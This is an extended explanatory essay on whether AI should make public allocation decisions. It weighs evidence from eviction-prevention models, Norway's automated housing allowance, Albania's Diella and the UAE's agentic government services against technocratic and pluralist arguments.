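# The efficiency argument for government by AI

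## The argument and the terms it uses

The efficiency argument for government by AI is the claim that machines should take over public decisions because they would allocate money, goods and energy better than human institutions do. "Human institutions" are the markets, public administrations, courts and elected bodies through which people now decide who gets what. "AI governance" here means government by AI, with a machine making some or all of the decisions, although the term often refers to the rules that governments and companies set for AI.

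Rent aid is an everyday example. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can help about 100 tenants a month who face eviction by paying the rent they owe. Tenants who know about the scheme call a helpline, join a waiting list and hope that a social worker reaches their name before the landlord evicts them. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that looks at every tenant in the county with a recent eviction case, including those who never called, and ranks them by their predicted chance of turning to homeless services within 12 months. On past data, about 20 of the 100 tenants at the top of the model's list later used those services, compared with about 3 on a list built to approximate the county's queue.

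The queue fairly represents how people have usually done this job. According to Vox's *Homeless people in the US aren’t getting the services they need* (2024), American homeless services long operated first come, first served or by something like a lottery, until the federal housing department began requiring standardised assessment in 2012.

Vajiac and colleagues designed the Allegheny model to support social workers, and they advise against full automation. The finding that the model identifies tenants at higher risk is not enough to show that the county should let it decide who gets the money. That conclusion requires several further claims.

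### The four premises

1. There is a standard of good allocation, so that one way of sharing out resources can be better than another.
2. Machines meet that standard better than human institutions do.
3. Whoever meets the standard better should make the decision.
4. The costs of handing the decision over do not cancel the gain.

The conclusion is that machines should make the decision. It follows only if all four premises hold. If one fails, it might still be right for machines to decide, but for a reason other than efficiency. Others divide the argument differently. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, uses three premises and grants that the argument fails if machines do not find better policies.

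"Better" means nothing without a standard to judge by. Two members of a housing board can agree on every forecast and still disagree about how to spend the money, because one wants the fewest people to end up homeless and the other wants to help whoever has waited longest. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) cites local findings that Los Angeles's system gave housing at equal rates across racial groups, yet Black residents in permanent supportive housing returned to homelessness more often than others. No forecast can settle whether the city owes people equal rates of housing or equal results. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) criticises allocation tools for assuming that an optimal solution exists at all. Assessing premise 1 therefore requires asking what "efficient" means, since economists alone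 use the word in several senses, and which values it contains.

Premise 2 is a factual comparison, and whether it holds depends heavily on what the machine is compared with. Vajiac and colleagues also tried a simple rule, which ranks tenants by how recently they last used a homeless service. It found 15 future service users per 100, against 3 for the approximated queue and 20 for the best models, so most of the improvement came from a rule that a clerk could apply with a spreadsheet. Testing this premise means asking whether a machine can have the knowledge that allocation needs, and what happened when machines allocated real resources.

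Premise 3 moves the argument from skill to authority, which raises the question of whether better results give a right to decide. A retired accountant might run the county budget better than the treasurer does, but few people would think this entitles her to take over. Perhaps public decisions are different, or perhaps a large enough gap in skill changes the answer.

Premise 4 can fail even when the other three hold. A tenant whom the machine wrongly turns down needs someone to explain the refusal and correct it. A county that has laid off its social workers may have nobody left who can do the job when it wants people to do it again. These cases raise two more questions, which are who answers for a machine's decision and whether people can take back a decision they have handed over.

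### Three degrees of delegation

Delegation means handing a decision to a machine, and it comes in three degrees. The machine can advise, decide within limits while people can override it, or have the final say. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher borrows a similar scale from the debate about military drones and applies it to tax enforcement. With a human "in the loop", software picks out people to audit when an official asks it to. With a human "on the loop", it sifts the data continuously and issues recommendations or even court summonses, which officials can decline to carry out. With humans "out of the loop", the software does everything.

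Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to advise case managers on who is at high risk of homelessness. The case managers contact the people it lists, work with them for about six months and spend an average of $6,469 on each. *The Homelessness Prevention Unit*, published by the California Policy Lab, the University of California group that supplies the model, reports that people on the list become homeless at nearly 3.5 times the rate of the eligible population as a whole. But in a test on data from 2019, the list missed most of the people who became homeless, between 56% and 65% depending on their racial or ethnic group.

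Norway's Housing Bank, the state agency that pays housing allowance to people with low incomes and high housing costs, has gone one degree further. Software works out each month whether an applicant meets the conditions and how much is due, and staff get involved only when somebody appeals. According to Regjeringen's *Endringar i bustøttelova (handsaming av personopplysningar og automatiserte avgjerder)*, a Norwegian government bill of March 2026, the agency makes more than 1.5 million decisions a year in some periods and pays out roughly 3 to 4 billion kroner a year. Efficient use of resources is among the government's reasons for automating. In the bill, the government also concedes that the Housing Bank lacked the specific legal basis that European data protection law requires for decisions of this kind. Parliament voted on 5 June 2026 to provide that basis. Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 71*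 (2026) lets the agency decide by automated processing alone and gives the applicant a right to manual review.

The best-known example of the third degree is so far only a promise. In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented an AI "minister" called Diella and put it in charge of public procurement. 444's *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált miniszter került az albán kormányba* (2025) reported that decisions on tenders would pass from the ministries to Diella step by step. But Rama has also said that his government is not delegating final decisions to it, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). A year after the appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency still described the project as in development, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Albeu's *After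 “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama has since changed the original plan so that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. Diella shows what a government might mean by giving a machine the final say, but provides no evidence about how that would work in practice.

Evidence from advisory systems can't fill the gap by itself, as a programme in Los Angeles shows. California Policy Lab's *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* compares 335 people who enrolled in the programme with 1,285 who were on the same list and got a referral but did not enrol. Over 18 months, the enrolled group's use of street outreach or interim housing was 71% lower, after statistical adjustment. People who enrol may differ from people who don't in ways that the adjustment misses, so California Policy Lab treats the result as an association and is running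 a randomised trial, which it expects to conclude in 2027. Even if the trial confirms the whole effect, it will have tested the list, case manager and cash as a package, so it won't show what happens when the model awards the cash without a case manager.

Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 5 are bad, and staff catch 4 of the 5. The programme's record shows one bad decision in a hundred, but without the staff the same model would produce five. If staff often overrule good recommendations, the record instead understates how well the machine would do alone. Either way, somebody has to test the third degree itself, and even a good result would bear mainly on premise 2 and leave open whether the machine has a right to decide.

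The degrees are also hard to tell apart in practice. Danaher points out that some systems rely on factors too complex for people to follow, so a human overseer may be poorly equipped to second-guess them. If an official has the formal power to override a system but no grounds for doing so, the system's decision is close to final.

### Predictive models, optimisers and agents

How much authority a machine has is separate from what kind of machine it is. The Norwegian software has a great deal of authority but very little sophistication, because it only performs a calculation fixed by rules that leave no room for discretion. The efficiency argument usually concerns machines that do more than this, and there are three kinds to distinguish.

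A predictive model uses patterns in past data to estimate how likely something is. The Allegheny model takes in about 7,000 pieces of information on each tenant and returns a risk score. People, not the model, set the rule "help the 100 highest scores". That rule assumes that the tenants at highest risk are also those whom the money would help most, which the model cannot check. Vajiac and colleagues note that their data do not show what would have happened to the same tenants under a different allocation.

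An optimising system, or optimiser, looks for the best available option. It needs a goal written as a formula that scores every option (the objective function), limits such as a budget or a number of places, and a method of searching for the best-scoring option within those limits. For example, two households might be candidates for one place in an intensive housing programme. Household A has a 60% risk of returning to homelessness without the place and 55% with it, while household B has a 40% risk without it and 15% with it. Ranking by risk without the place would put A first, but an optimiser set to minimise expected returns to homelessness would give the place to B, because the expected number of returns is then 0.75 (0.60 + 0.15) rather than 0.95 (0.55 + 0.40).

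Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, did this on paper with the records of about 10,000 households in an American metropolitan area. First, a predictive model estimated each household's chance of coming back to the homeless system within two years under each available service. Then an optimiser assigned households to services, week by week. In symbols, with $p_{ij}$ for the predicted chance that household $i$ returns after service $j$, and $x_{ij}$ equal to 1 if the household gets that service and 0 if not, the task is to

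$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j} x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for each } i, \quad \sum_{i} x_{ij} \le c_j \text{ for each } j,$$

where $c_j$ is the number of places in service $j$. Each household gets one service, and no service takes more households than it has room for.

The model predicted 2,855 returns under the providers' actual allocation and 2,611 under the optimised one. In reality 2,765 households returned, so the reduction is 244 compared with the model's prediction for the actual allocation, or 154 compared with what happened. But the optimised allocation raised the predicted risk for 21% of households. The formula counted only the total, so the search could raise some households' risk to lower the total. Kube and colleagues then added a limit that no household's risk could rise by more than five percentage points, and the predicted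 total hardly changed. An optimiser's recommendations depend on the goal and limits that people set, and adding one limit can matter a good deal to a fifth of the households.

An AI agent carries out a task by taking steps itself, such as opening a file, filling in a form or making a payment. The newest version of Diella is a modest example, at least as its promotional video describes it. According to 24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, a citizen states a request in ordinary language, and the system opens the right online service and helps with the steps until the document is ready. An agent may use a predictive model or an optimiser along the way, but it differs from them because its output is an action. A bad forecast does no harm until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent that misjudges a case may already have made a payment.

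### Legitimacy and the two ways of judging it

Legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to issue binding decisions. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has this right. People can be wrong about this, since they may accept a popular usurper who lacks the right or stop believing in a lawful court that still has it.

Surveys can measure at most what people believe, and often they measure a vaguer attitude. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75% of Chinese respondents and 31% of British ones. Those answers show interest in the idea, or perhaps irritation with politicians. A respondent could give them without having any view on whether anyone would be obliged to obey a machine's orders.

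Philosophers disagree about where legitimacy comes from. Instrumentalism is the view that a way of deciding is justified only by its results. An instrumentalist choosing between a lottery for flats, a council vote and an optimiser would pick whichever works best.

Proceduralism is the view that a way of deciding is justified at least partly by how it treats people, whatever the results. A proceduralist will want to know whether tenants could understand the ranking, contest it and have a say in how it works, even if the ranking is never wrong. Danaher uses narrower labels. He calls people "pure proceduralists" if they look mainly to the procedure's own virtues, and puts those who also count results, including himself, in a separate "mixed" category.

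The strength of premise 3 depends largely on which of these views one holds. An instrumentalist who accepts that a machine allocates better has little reason to oppose letting it decide, apart from the drawbacks of the handover itself. A proceduralist can accept every performance figure from Allegheny County and still hold that the tenants should have had a say.

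## The case for letting machines decide

The efficiency argument is older than the computer. In the 1930s, a movement in the United States and Canada claimed that engineers could run North American industry better than businessmen and politicians did. Its leader, Howard Scott, had learned some engineering on construction sites and had no formal higher education. In 1919 he gathered a group of engineers and scientists in New York to measure how much the continent's industry wasted, but they disbanded in 1921 without finishing the survey. The Depression gave him a much larger audience, because factories stood idle while millions of people could not afford their products. In 1933 Scott and the geophysicist M. King Hubbert founded Technocracy Inc.

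### Engineers, energy certificates and computers

The movement's textbook was Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course*, which first appeared in 1934 and is largely credited to Hubbert. The movement believed the right way to run a society followed from physics, and *Technocracy Study Course Supplement to lesson 21* (2010) counts 20 of the course's 22 lessons as basic science. Lesson 21, reproduced in the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010), starts from the claim that events on earth are events of matter and energy, then presents a design for governing the continent.

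According to *The Solution*, a summary of the plan from a university course, a committee of experts would administer North America, and engineers would run the industries they had experience in. They would earn their posts by showing competence in earlier jobs. Their task would be to produce the goods society needed as efficiently as possible, and the government would have no religious or ethical programme to impose.

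Money would go as well. *Energy Accounting*, one of the movement's own briefs, calls every form of money inadequate for distributing goods in an economy of abundance. The reasoning was that prices depend on scarcity, so businesses that live by prices have to keep goods scarce, if necessary by leaving factories idle. Energy certificates were to replace money, in four steps:

1. Engineers add up the energy that industry can use over a period and set aside what public services and new plant need.
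2. They divide the rest equally and issue each person certificates for one share.
3. Every product costs the amount of energy that went into making and delivering it. The buyer gives up certificates for that amount, and the shop cancels them.
4. The cancelled certificates show what people took and where, and the engineers plan production from that record.

Suppose 1,000 units of energy are left for 100 people. Each person gets certificates for 10 units, and a coat that took 0.2 units to make costs 0.2 units, however many people want one. The certificates carry the holder's name and expire at the end of the period, so nobody can save them, lend them or spend somebody else's.

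The scheme gave the engineers a clear standard, as premise 1 of the efficiency argument requires. But the energy used to make something is a poor guide to what people want. Two flats that took the same energy to build would cost the same even if one overlooked the sea and the other a slaughterhouse, so the certificates alone could not determine who got the sea view.

Jacque Fresco, an American designer who died in 2017, proposed giving the engineers' job to computers. In *The Best That Money Can't Buy* (2002) he described a "resource-based economy", in which the earth's resources belong to everyone and people get goods and services without money, barter or credit. Sensors would monitor farmland, stocks and transport, and computers would use the data to direct production and distribution. Fresco thought most political disputes were technical questions that people tried to answer with opinions.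 He believed a society that knew how much water, soil and energy it had could work out what to do, as an engineer works out what load a bridge will bear.

Economists were already disputing in the 1930s whether a central planner could do without prices. Fresco's plan has a more basic problem, because it relies on abundance, and nobody needs a particularly good allocator when there is enough for everyone. When something is scarce, as livers for transplant are, measuring the supply doesn't settle who should get it. Neither Scott nor Fresco ever got to test his scheme on an economy.

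### Sætra's decision box

Sætra asks for much less than Fresco did. He keeps politics and hands only part of it to machines. His argument has three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and finding out what those values are is the first purpose of politics.
2. It should carry out the policies that come out best by that standard.
3. In certain areas of science, engineering, and complex social and economic policy, AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies.

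If all three are true, the machine should have the power to find and enact policy in those areas. The conclusion applies only to "certain areas", so a machine's skill at designing taxes, for example, would not justify giving it authority over criminal sentencing unless somebody showed that it was better at that too.

To avoid arguing about what AI can do today, Sætra asks the reader to imagine that a society has found a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People feed it information, goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it does significantly better than human experts at reaching the goals it is given, and so far nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how it reasons, even in hindsight. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

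Sætra thinks that not understanding how an AI reaches its decisions is a weak reason to refuse to let it decide. Politicians already rely on economists whose methods they can't follow, and they judge a tax reform by its likely effects. A more capable adviser is useful because it can reach answers that people couldn't reach themselves, and if they insist on following every step, they restrict the AI to reasoning they could have done without it.

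The example is persuasive partly because it assumes the box has been tested, which is the hardest part. A society can check a traffic plan within weeks, but a pension reform may take forty years to show whether it worked, and by then the economy has changed. A good record is also evidence only for conditions like those the box has already faced. Sætra himself makes this point about real machines, noting that Covid-19 disrupted many models trained on normal behaviour.

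He calls his defence "shallow" because the three premises support only a preliminary conclusion, which must still be defended against five objections: that people need political activity to flourish, that a government without their participation lacks legitimacy, that machines cannot be moral, that nobody can see how they decide, and that nobody is clearly accountable for the result. He replies to the objection about morality that if machines must never make decisions that affect people's wellbeing, self-driving cars and systems that help drivers brake would have to be banned. Since almost nobody accepts that, he concludes that the real issue is who bears responsibility for the machine. This is a good argument against a total ban, but it doesn't show that a decision about somebody's liberty is like a decision about brake pressure.

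Sætra accepts machine government only on three conditions. People must keep democratic control of society's basic values and direction. The system must be supervised for bias and other unintended effects. And there must be a backup so that people can step in when the machine fails, or reduce its role if they change their minds.

Supervision matters because real AI systems come from companies, most of which want to make a profit, and putting a machine in power to some extent puts its makers in power. Sætra says that if the box had no human maker, no group would have a reason to object to its rule. His thought experiment therefore supports delegation to a machine that no one owns, and he needs the conditions to extend the argument to a machine that someone owns.

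### What people are bad at

Premise 2 of the efficiency argument compares machines with people, so its supporters can defend it by praising machines or by criticising people. Bartlett (2016), in *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, mostly criticises people. He lists human weaknesses that affect government: limited memory and intelligence, trouble with complex information, vested interests, emotion, and loyalty to one's own group. He points out that people can hold only about seven unrelated items in mind at once, yet they try to manage a world of nearly 200 countries. Each generation also has to relearn what the last one knew, whereas when one self-driving car makes a fatal mistake, its makers can pass the lesson to every other car.

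Bartlett then cites estimates of American presidents' IQs from the "Lovenstein Institute" of Scranton, Pennsylvania, which range from 91 for George W. Bush to 182 for Bill Clinton. The list is a hoax that circulated by email in 2001. The institute did not exist, and *The Guardian* printed the figures that summer before correcting itself. Bartlett's main argument does not depend on them, because he thinks that even an IQ above 150 is of little help with the complexity of government. His mistake is a fair example of the human error he complains about, but a machine trained on text from the internet might have repeated it.

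His point about memory is also weaker than it looks, because presidents don't govern from memory. Governments have files, statistics offices and thousands of specialists who already use computers, so the fair comparison is between a machine and that whole organisation. Such an organisation does lack attention at the top, because a cabinet that meets for three hours a week can discuss only a few things properly, however many officials prepare the papers.

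Other research supports Bartlett's side better than his own evidence does. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) compared experts' judgements with those of formulas in 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only a small minority of studies. This is good evidence for using formulas to predict whether a patient will relapse, but weaker evidence for using them to run a ministry, where cases are less alike and officials often have to choose their goals.

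Elections can also discourage governments from planning for the long term. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. A machine has no election to win, so it could spend the money on flood walls. But under Sætra's conditions people still set the machine's goals, and voters who care little about the next flood could choose goals that give preventing it low priority.

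Supporters of machine decisions often cite *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) as evidence of human bias. It found that eight Israeli judges granted about 65% of parole requests just after a food break and hardly any just before the next one, and software doesn't get hungry. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session, and that such prisoners tend to be refused parole at any time of day. The order of cases may therefore explain more of the pattern than hunger does.

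Reducing corruption is perhaps the simplest argument for government by AI. Replacing officials with software removes people who could take bribes or give contracts to a relative's firm. The software's owners, its suppliers and the people who write its instructions could still do these things, so whether corruption falls depends on how easily outsiders can inspect them.

Sætra claims only that rule by AI could be better than what people have now, not that it would be perfect. He would welcome a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. If existing bureaucracies are opaque, an equally opaque machine that makes better decisions is an improvement on them. Danaher disagrees, arguing that the opacity people put up with today is no reason to accept a more serious form of it. Both can be right, because Sætra's argument covers a machine no more opaque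 than the bureaucracy it replaces, while Danaher expects the machine's opacity to be worse.

A fair comparison has to be realistic about both sides. Comparing actual parliaments, with their lobbyists and all-night sittings, to an imaginary AI with no known errors is as much a mistake as comparing actual AI to an idealized parliament.

### The climate version

Better decisions don't seem to be enough to solve some problems, because governments already know roughly what to do and don't do it. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh examines this version of the argument in *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021). The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which argues that people without a common power over them live in fear of one another, so it is rational for them to submit to a sovereign. Humanity would give up much of its freedom to a green Leviathan, an authority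 working through AI, to keep the planet habitable.

A small example shows why someone might want government by AI. Suppose each of ten countries can cut its emissions. Cutting takes 3 units of welfare from the country that does it and gives 1 unit to every country, including itself. If all ten cut, each gains $10 \times 1 - 3 = 7$. But whatever the others do, a country ends up 2 ahead by refusing, because it avoids losing 3 and forgoes only 1. If every country reasons this way, none cuts and all get 0. An authority that could force all ten to cut would leave each one better off by its own reckoning.

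AI is relevant because enforcement on that scale requires a great deal of information. A machine could track emissions from power stations, ships and homes, forecast the effect of each limit, and adjust the limits as conditions changed. Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match from second to second, and automatic controls already do much of the balancing. The green Leviathan would extend this kind of control to how much people heat their homes, what they eat and how far they travel.

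In the example, though, the gain comes from compulsion, and a human authority with enough power could compel the ten countries just as well. The case for a machine has to be that it would monitor countries more closely, or that rival states would trust it when they wouldn't trust each other. They would find it hard to trust a machine that one of them had built. There are also many options between no agreement and a world sovereign, including treaties that penalize countries for leaving.

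Coeckelbergh uses the green Leviathan to test what people mean by freedom, but he does not want one. He rejects the idea that people must choose between doing as they like and obeying a machine. He prefers a wider notion of freedom that includes the conditions people need to live well together, which a ruined climate would destroy. Sætra adds that, historically, technocracy tends to flourish in times of panic and crisis, when the need for efficient policy looks most obvious. People also have the least patience at such times for checking whether the proposed ruler works.

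### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is trying a version of the idea on a large scale. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The announcement, published by the state news agency WAM as *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government gives the usual reasons: lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services. It also wants to be the first in the world to do this.

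Ministers have a personal interest in moving fast, because the government will assess them partly on how quickly they adopt the technology. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026), each ministry also has a team, headed by its minister, that sets targets and chooses the indicators for judging the change. Ministers therefore have a reason to want good results and also help decide what counts as a good result.

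The first four agents, launched in May, are modest. The National says one helps purchasing teams find suppliers, another checks data for tax audits, a third gives customer service staff information while they deal with the public, and the last manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults. In September the cabinet got its own system, which counts as advice on the scale of delegation. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that 32 AI assistants will analyse policies and draft laws, compare them with past cabinet decisions and make recommendations to ministers.

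Officials keep other decisions for themselves. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, said in October that his government had reviewed all its services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, while the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* also quotes him as calling any effect on human livelihood "a red line". Every federal agent has to connect to a central system that logs its actions, and people and other AI systems audit the agents.

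That red line would exclude the rent aid in Allegheny County, along with most decisions about who gets scarce help. So the government that has taken the efficiency argument furthest is holding back from the cases where better allocation would matter most. The line is also hard to draw. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) reports that Ajman, one of the seven emirates, has used an agent to renew a trade licence. Renewal is routine paperwork when the system approves it, but a refusal may force a shop to close.

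The meaning of "half of government" is also uncertain. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, an IT executive at Reem Finance, says the target is achievable if it counts services in which AI plays some part. He expects questions of trust and accountability to keep machines from deciding complex matters alone. The 50% could include services in which an agent checks a form as well as those in which it rules on the application.

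The figures for the federal government as a whole are so far targets. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists several from the strategy the cabinet approved in November, including cutting the time operations take by at least half and improving the "quality and accuracy" of government output by 90%. The 90% target would be hard to check without knowing how the government measures accuracy now.

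The most detailed results come from the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA), the emirate's utility. WAM's *DEWA transforms 76% of services to agentic AI within 90 days* (2026) gives DEWA's figures for September. Connecting a customer's electricity and water now takes about two minutes instead of eight, and the daily matching of payments to accounts takes 12 minutes instead of four hours. Software now assigns fault reports, a job that used to depend on 16 coordinators. This is somewhat at odds with a statement reported in Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*, where Mohammad Al Gergawi, who chairs the national committee for the project, says that agentic AI "does not replace people".

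By December DEWA had converted all 21 of its services to agentic AI, according to WAM's *DEWA transforms 100% of services into agentic AI-powered services in five months* (2026). Approving drawings for infrastructure projects now takes 95% less time, which saves more than 4,700 working hours a year, about the hours of two or three full-time employees. Incomplete refund applications have fallen by 63%.

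These savings are real if the numbers are right, but the numbers are DEWA's own and mostly measure speed. The count of services also makes the project look broader than it is. Of the 16 that DEWA had converted by September, 13 were on the list because they share the payment-matching system. Matching a payment to an account has a correct answer, which a computer can find faster than a clerk. That shows technical efficiency, meaning more output from the same input. It is weak evidence that a machine would distribute housing or medical care better than people do, which is the part of the efficiency argument that needs support.

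The Emirates also meet Sætra's conditions only in part. They have logs, audits and officials who can presumably switch an agent off. But Sætra asks for a democratic process to set the country's direction, whereas in the Emirates hereditary rulers set it, and a machine can pursue their goals as efficiently as it can a parliament's.

### What it costs to say no

Supporters of machine government also argue that their opponents must justify keeping people in charge, because if the machine is better, that choice harms people. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 critically ill callers survive when human dispatchers send out a city's ambulances, and 920 would survive with a machine in charge. If the city handles 1,000 such calls a year, keeping its human dispatchers results in 20 more deaths each year.

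Nobody can name those 20 people, which makes their deaths easy to ignore. If the machine sends an ambulance to the wrong street, there is a victim, a family and probably a newspaper story. Bartlett makes a related point, claiming that medical error is the third leading cause of death in the United States. Researchers dispute that ranking, which is extrapolated from a few small studies. The point holds even if the true figure is lower, since people accept a steady toll of human mistakes that they would find shocking in a new machine.

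In *Causes and Effects of My Disturbing Little Book* (1986), the psychologist Paul Meehl argues that it is unethical to forecast an important matter about a patient or a prisoner by a less accurate method and charge more for it, even if that method feels warmer. Governments may also be at a disadvantage if others go ahead without them. In Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026), Al Olama warns that those that fall behind risk "a widening capability gap".

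All of this depends on the word "if". Suppose the city thinks that the machine would probably save 20 more people a year, but that it might have a hidden fault and cost 60. With $p$ for the probability that it works, the expected number of lives saved is

$$20p - 60(1 - p) = 80p - 60,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75. At 60% confidence, switching over would be expected to cost 12 lives. A trial in one district could raise or lower that confidence at a much smaller risk, although if the machine does work, people elsewhere in the city will die while the trial runs.

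The city could also use the machine without giving it the final say, by letting it recommend an ambulance and leaving the decision to the dispatcher. If 915 callers then survive, five more people die each year than if the machine decided alone, compared with 20 more if dispatchers don't use it at all. If the dispatchers catch enough of the machine's mistakes that 925 survive, fewer people die than if the machine decided alone.

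## The case for keeping decisions with many people

A city can easily compare human and machine ambulance dispatchers, because almost everyone wants the callers to survive. Choosing between ambulances, libraries and lower taxes is harder, because residents want different things and may each have good reasons. Pluralism is the view that there are several real values, or several reasonable views of the good, and that no single scale ranks them. Pluralists think that much of politics consists of choosing between such values, and that the people who will live with the choice should make it, even if an AI would never miscalculate.

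### Values without a common scale

The best-known statement of this view is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), originally a 1958 lecture. Berlin argues that if people agreed about the ends of life, only questions about means would remain, and "experts or machines" could settle those. He thinks people disagree about ends because the ends themselves conflict. Liberty, equality, justice and security are all worth having, and a society often has to give up some of one to get more of another. Tutor de Ureta (2019), in *Incompatibility, Incommensurability, and Rationality in Value Pluralism*, takes Berlin to mean that a society cannot fully achieve two such values at once, which leaves room for compromise. Berlin also denies that the values share a common scale for working out the right compromise.

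A small budget shows the difficulty. A county has $1 million left. It can give $5,000 each to 200 households that would otherwise lose their homes, or pay for interpreters at 2,000 court hearings, at $500 each, so that people who speak little English can follow the case against them. An optimiser needs a single formula that covers both. With $H$ for homes saved, $C$ for hearings with an interpreter, and $w$ for the value of one such hearing compared with one home, the task is to

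$$\text{maximise } H + wC \quad \text{subject to} \quad 5000H + 500C \le 1{,}000{,}000.$$

Spending everything on rent aid scores 200, and spending everything on interpreters scores $2000w$. The optimiser therefore puts all the money into rent aid if $w$ is 0.09 and all of it into interpreters if $w$ is 0.11. The county's records can show what an interpreter costs and how many tenants face eviction, but they don't contain $w$. A more elaborate formula might split the money, but somebody would still have to choose its weights.

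Supporters of machine government can reply that a county council has the same problem. If the council pays for the interpreters, it acts as though $w$ were above 0.1, and an optimiser would at least disclose the number. This is a good argument for making councils explain their decisions. But Berlin would deny that there is a correct number. He complains that ranking all values on one scale reduces moral decisions to something a slide rule could do. A council that pays for interpreters this year and rent aid next year may have chosen reasonably both times.

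Parfit (1991) points out in *Isaiah Berlin* that values can be compared even without a common scale. Two things can be roughly similar in value without being exactly equal. If the $1 million could either rescue 200 households or pay for two interpreters, hardly anyone would hesitate to choose the households. So a pluralist can let a machine discard the clearly worse options, and disagrees with the efficiency argument only about who should choose among the rest.

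### Acting together while disagreeing

In *Law and Disagreement*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1999) starts with people rather than values, and his argument could work even if every political question had a right answer. He says that politics arises when people feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be. Friends can leave a disagreement about the ideal society unresolved, but residents who disagree about the $1 million still need a decision because the county has to do something with the money.

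*Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* (Latham-Gambi, 2020) explains why Waldron thinks it begs the question to choose a decision procedure by its results. People need a procedure because they disagree about which results are best, so they can't choose one by its results without first settling that disagreement. If the county tests an optimiser with $w$ set at 0.05, the machine will pass by funding rent aid, but residents who care more about the courts have no reason to accept the test.

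On this view, whoever writes the formula for a single optimiser settles a dispute for everyone, though every resident had a say in it and nobody was entitled to end it. Letting the machine choose its own weights doesn't help, because that still ends the dispute, without any resident having decided it.

Waldron favors deciding by vote. *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber 2002) quotes him as saying that giving each vote equal weight is "a way of respecting persons" as well as a practical device for getting things done. Fairness alone would not be enough. Latham-Gambi points out that picking a policy at random is also fair, but nobody would call the outcome something the citizens did together. The same could be said of a policy chosen by an impartial machine.

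People disagree about voting systems too, so Waldron's argument can also be used against elections. His best reply is probably that a majority vote doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whose view of the budget is correct, and that the losers can try again. Whether this gives the winners a right to rule is a separate question.

### Tasioulas on the optimising approach

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, applies pluralism to AI. He thinks that many people in AI science, business and government treat ethics as a matter of prediction and optimisation, in which the right act is whichever satisfies people's preferences most. His main example is *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Tasioulas objects that, on this approach, enough bloodthirsty spectators could justify feeding a few people to the lions. Preferences may also come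 from prejudice, false information or having got used to oppression. He thinks that ethics must consider what people ought to want, so their actual preferences can't be the final measure.

The lions are a problem for a formula that counts only the total. A designer can forbid some acts, much as Kube and colleagues capped the extra risk for any one household. But people also disagree about what to forbid, so somebody still has to make a political choice before the machine can start.

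Tasioulas proposes a "humanistic" ethics with three elements: a plurality of values, attention to procedures as well as outcomes, and participation. He illustrates the plurality of values with bail. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat a bail decision essentially as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. Tasioulas says that a judge should also consider how serious the charge is and what will happen to the accused person's dependants. Two judges could weigh these differently without either being wrong, so some of the variation that looks like error may be acceptable. It may still seem unfair to the defendant who gets the stricter judge, and Tasioulas admits that discretion and consistency are hard to balance.

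To show why procedures matter, he compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient mostly wants the right diagnosis and has little reason to care whether a doctor or a machine made it. He thinks a defendant loses something if a machine passes sentence, even if it is less biased than a human judge, because the rule of law involves citizens answering to one another. He relies on intuition for this claim, though, and a defendant facing five extra years from a biased judge might well prefer the machine.

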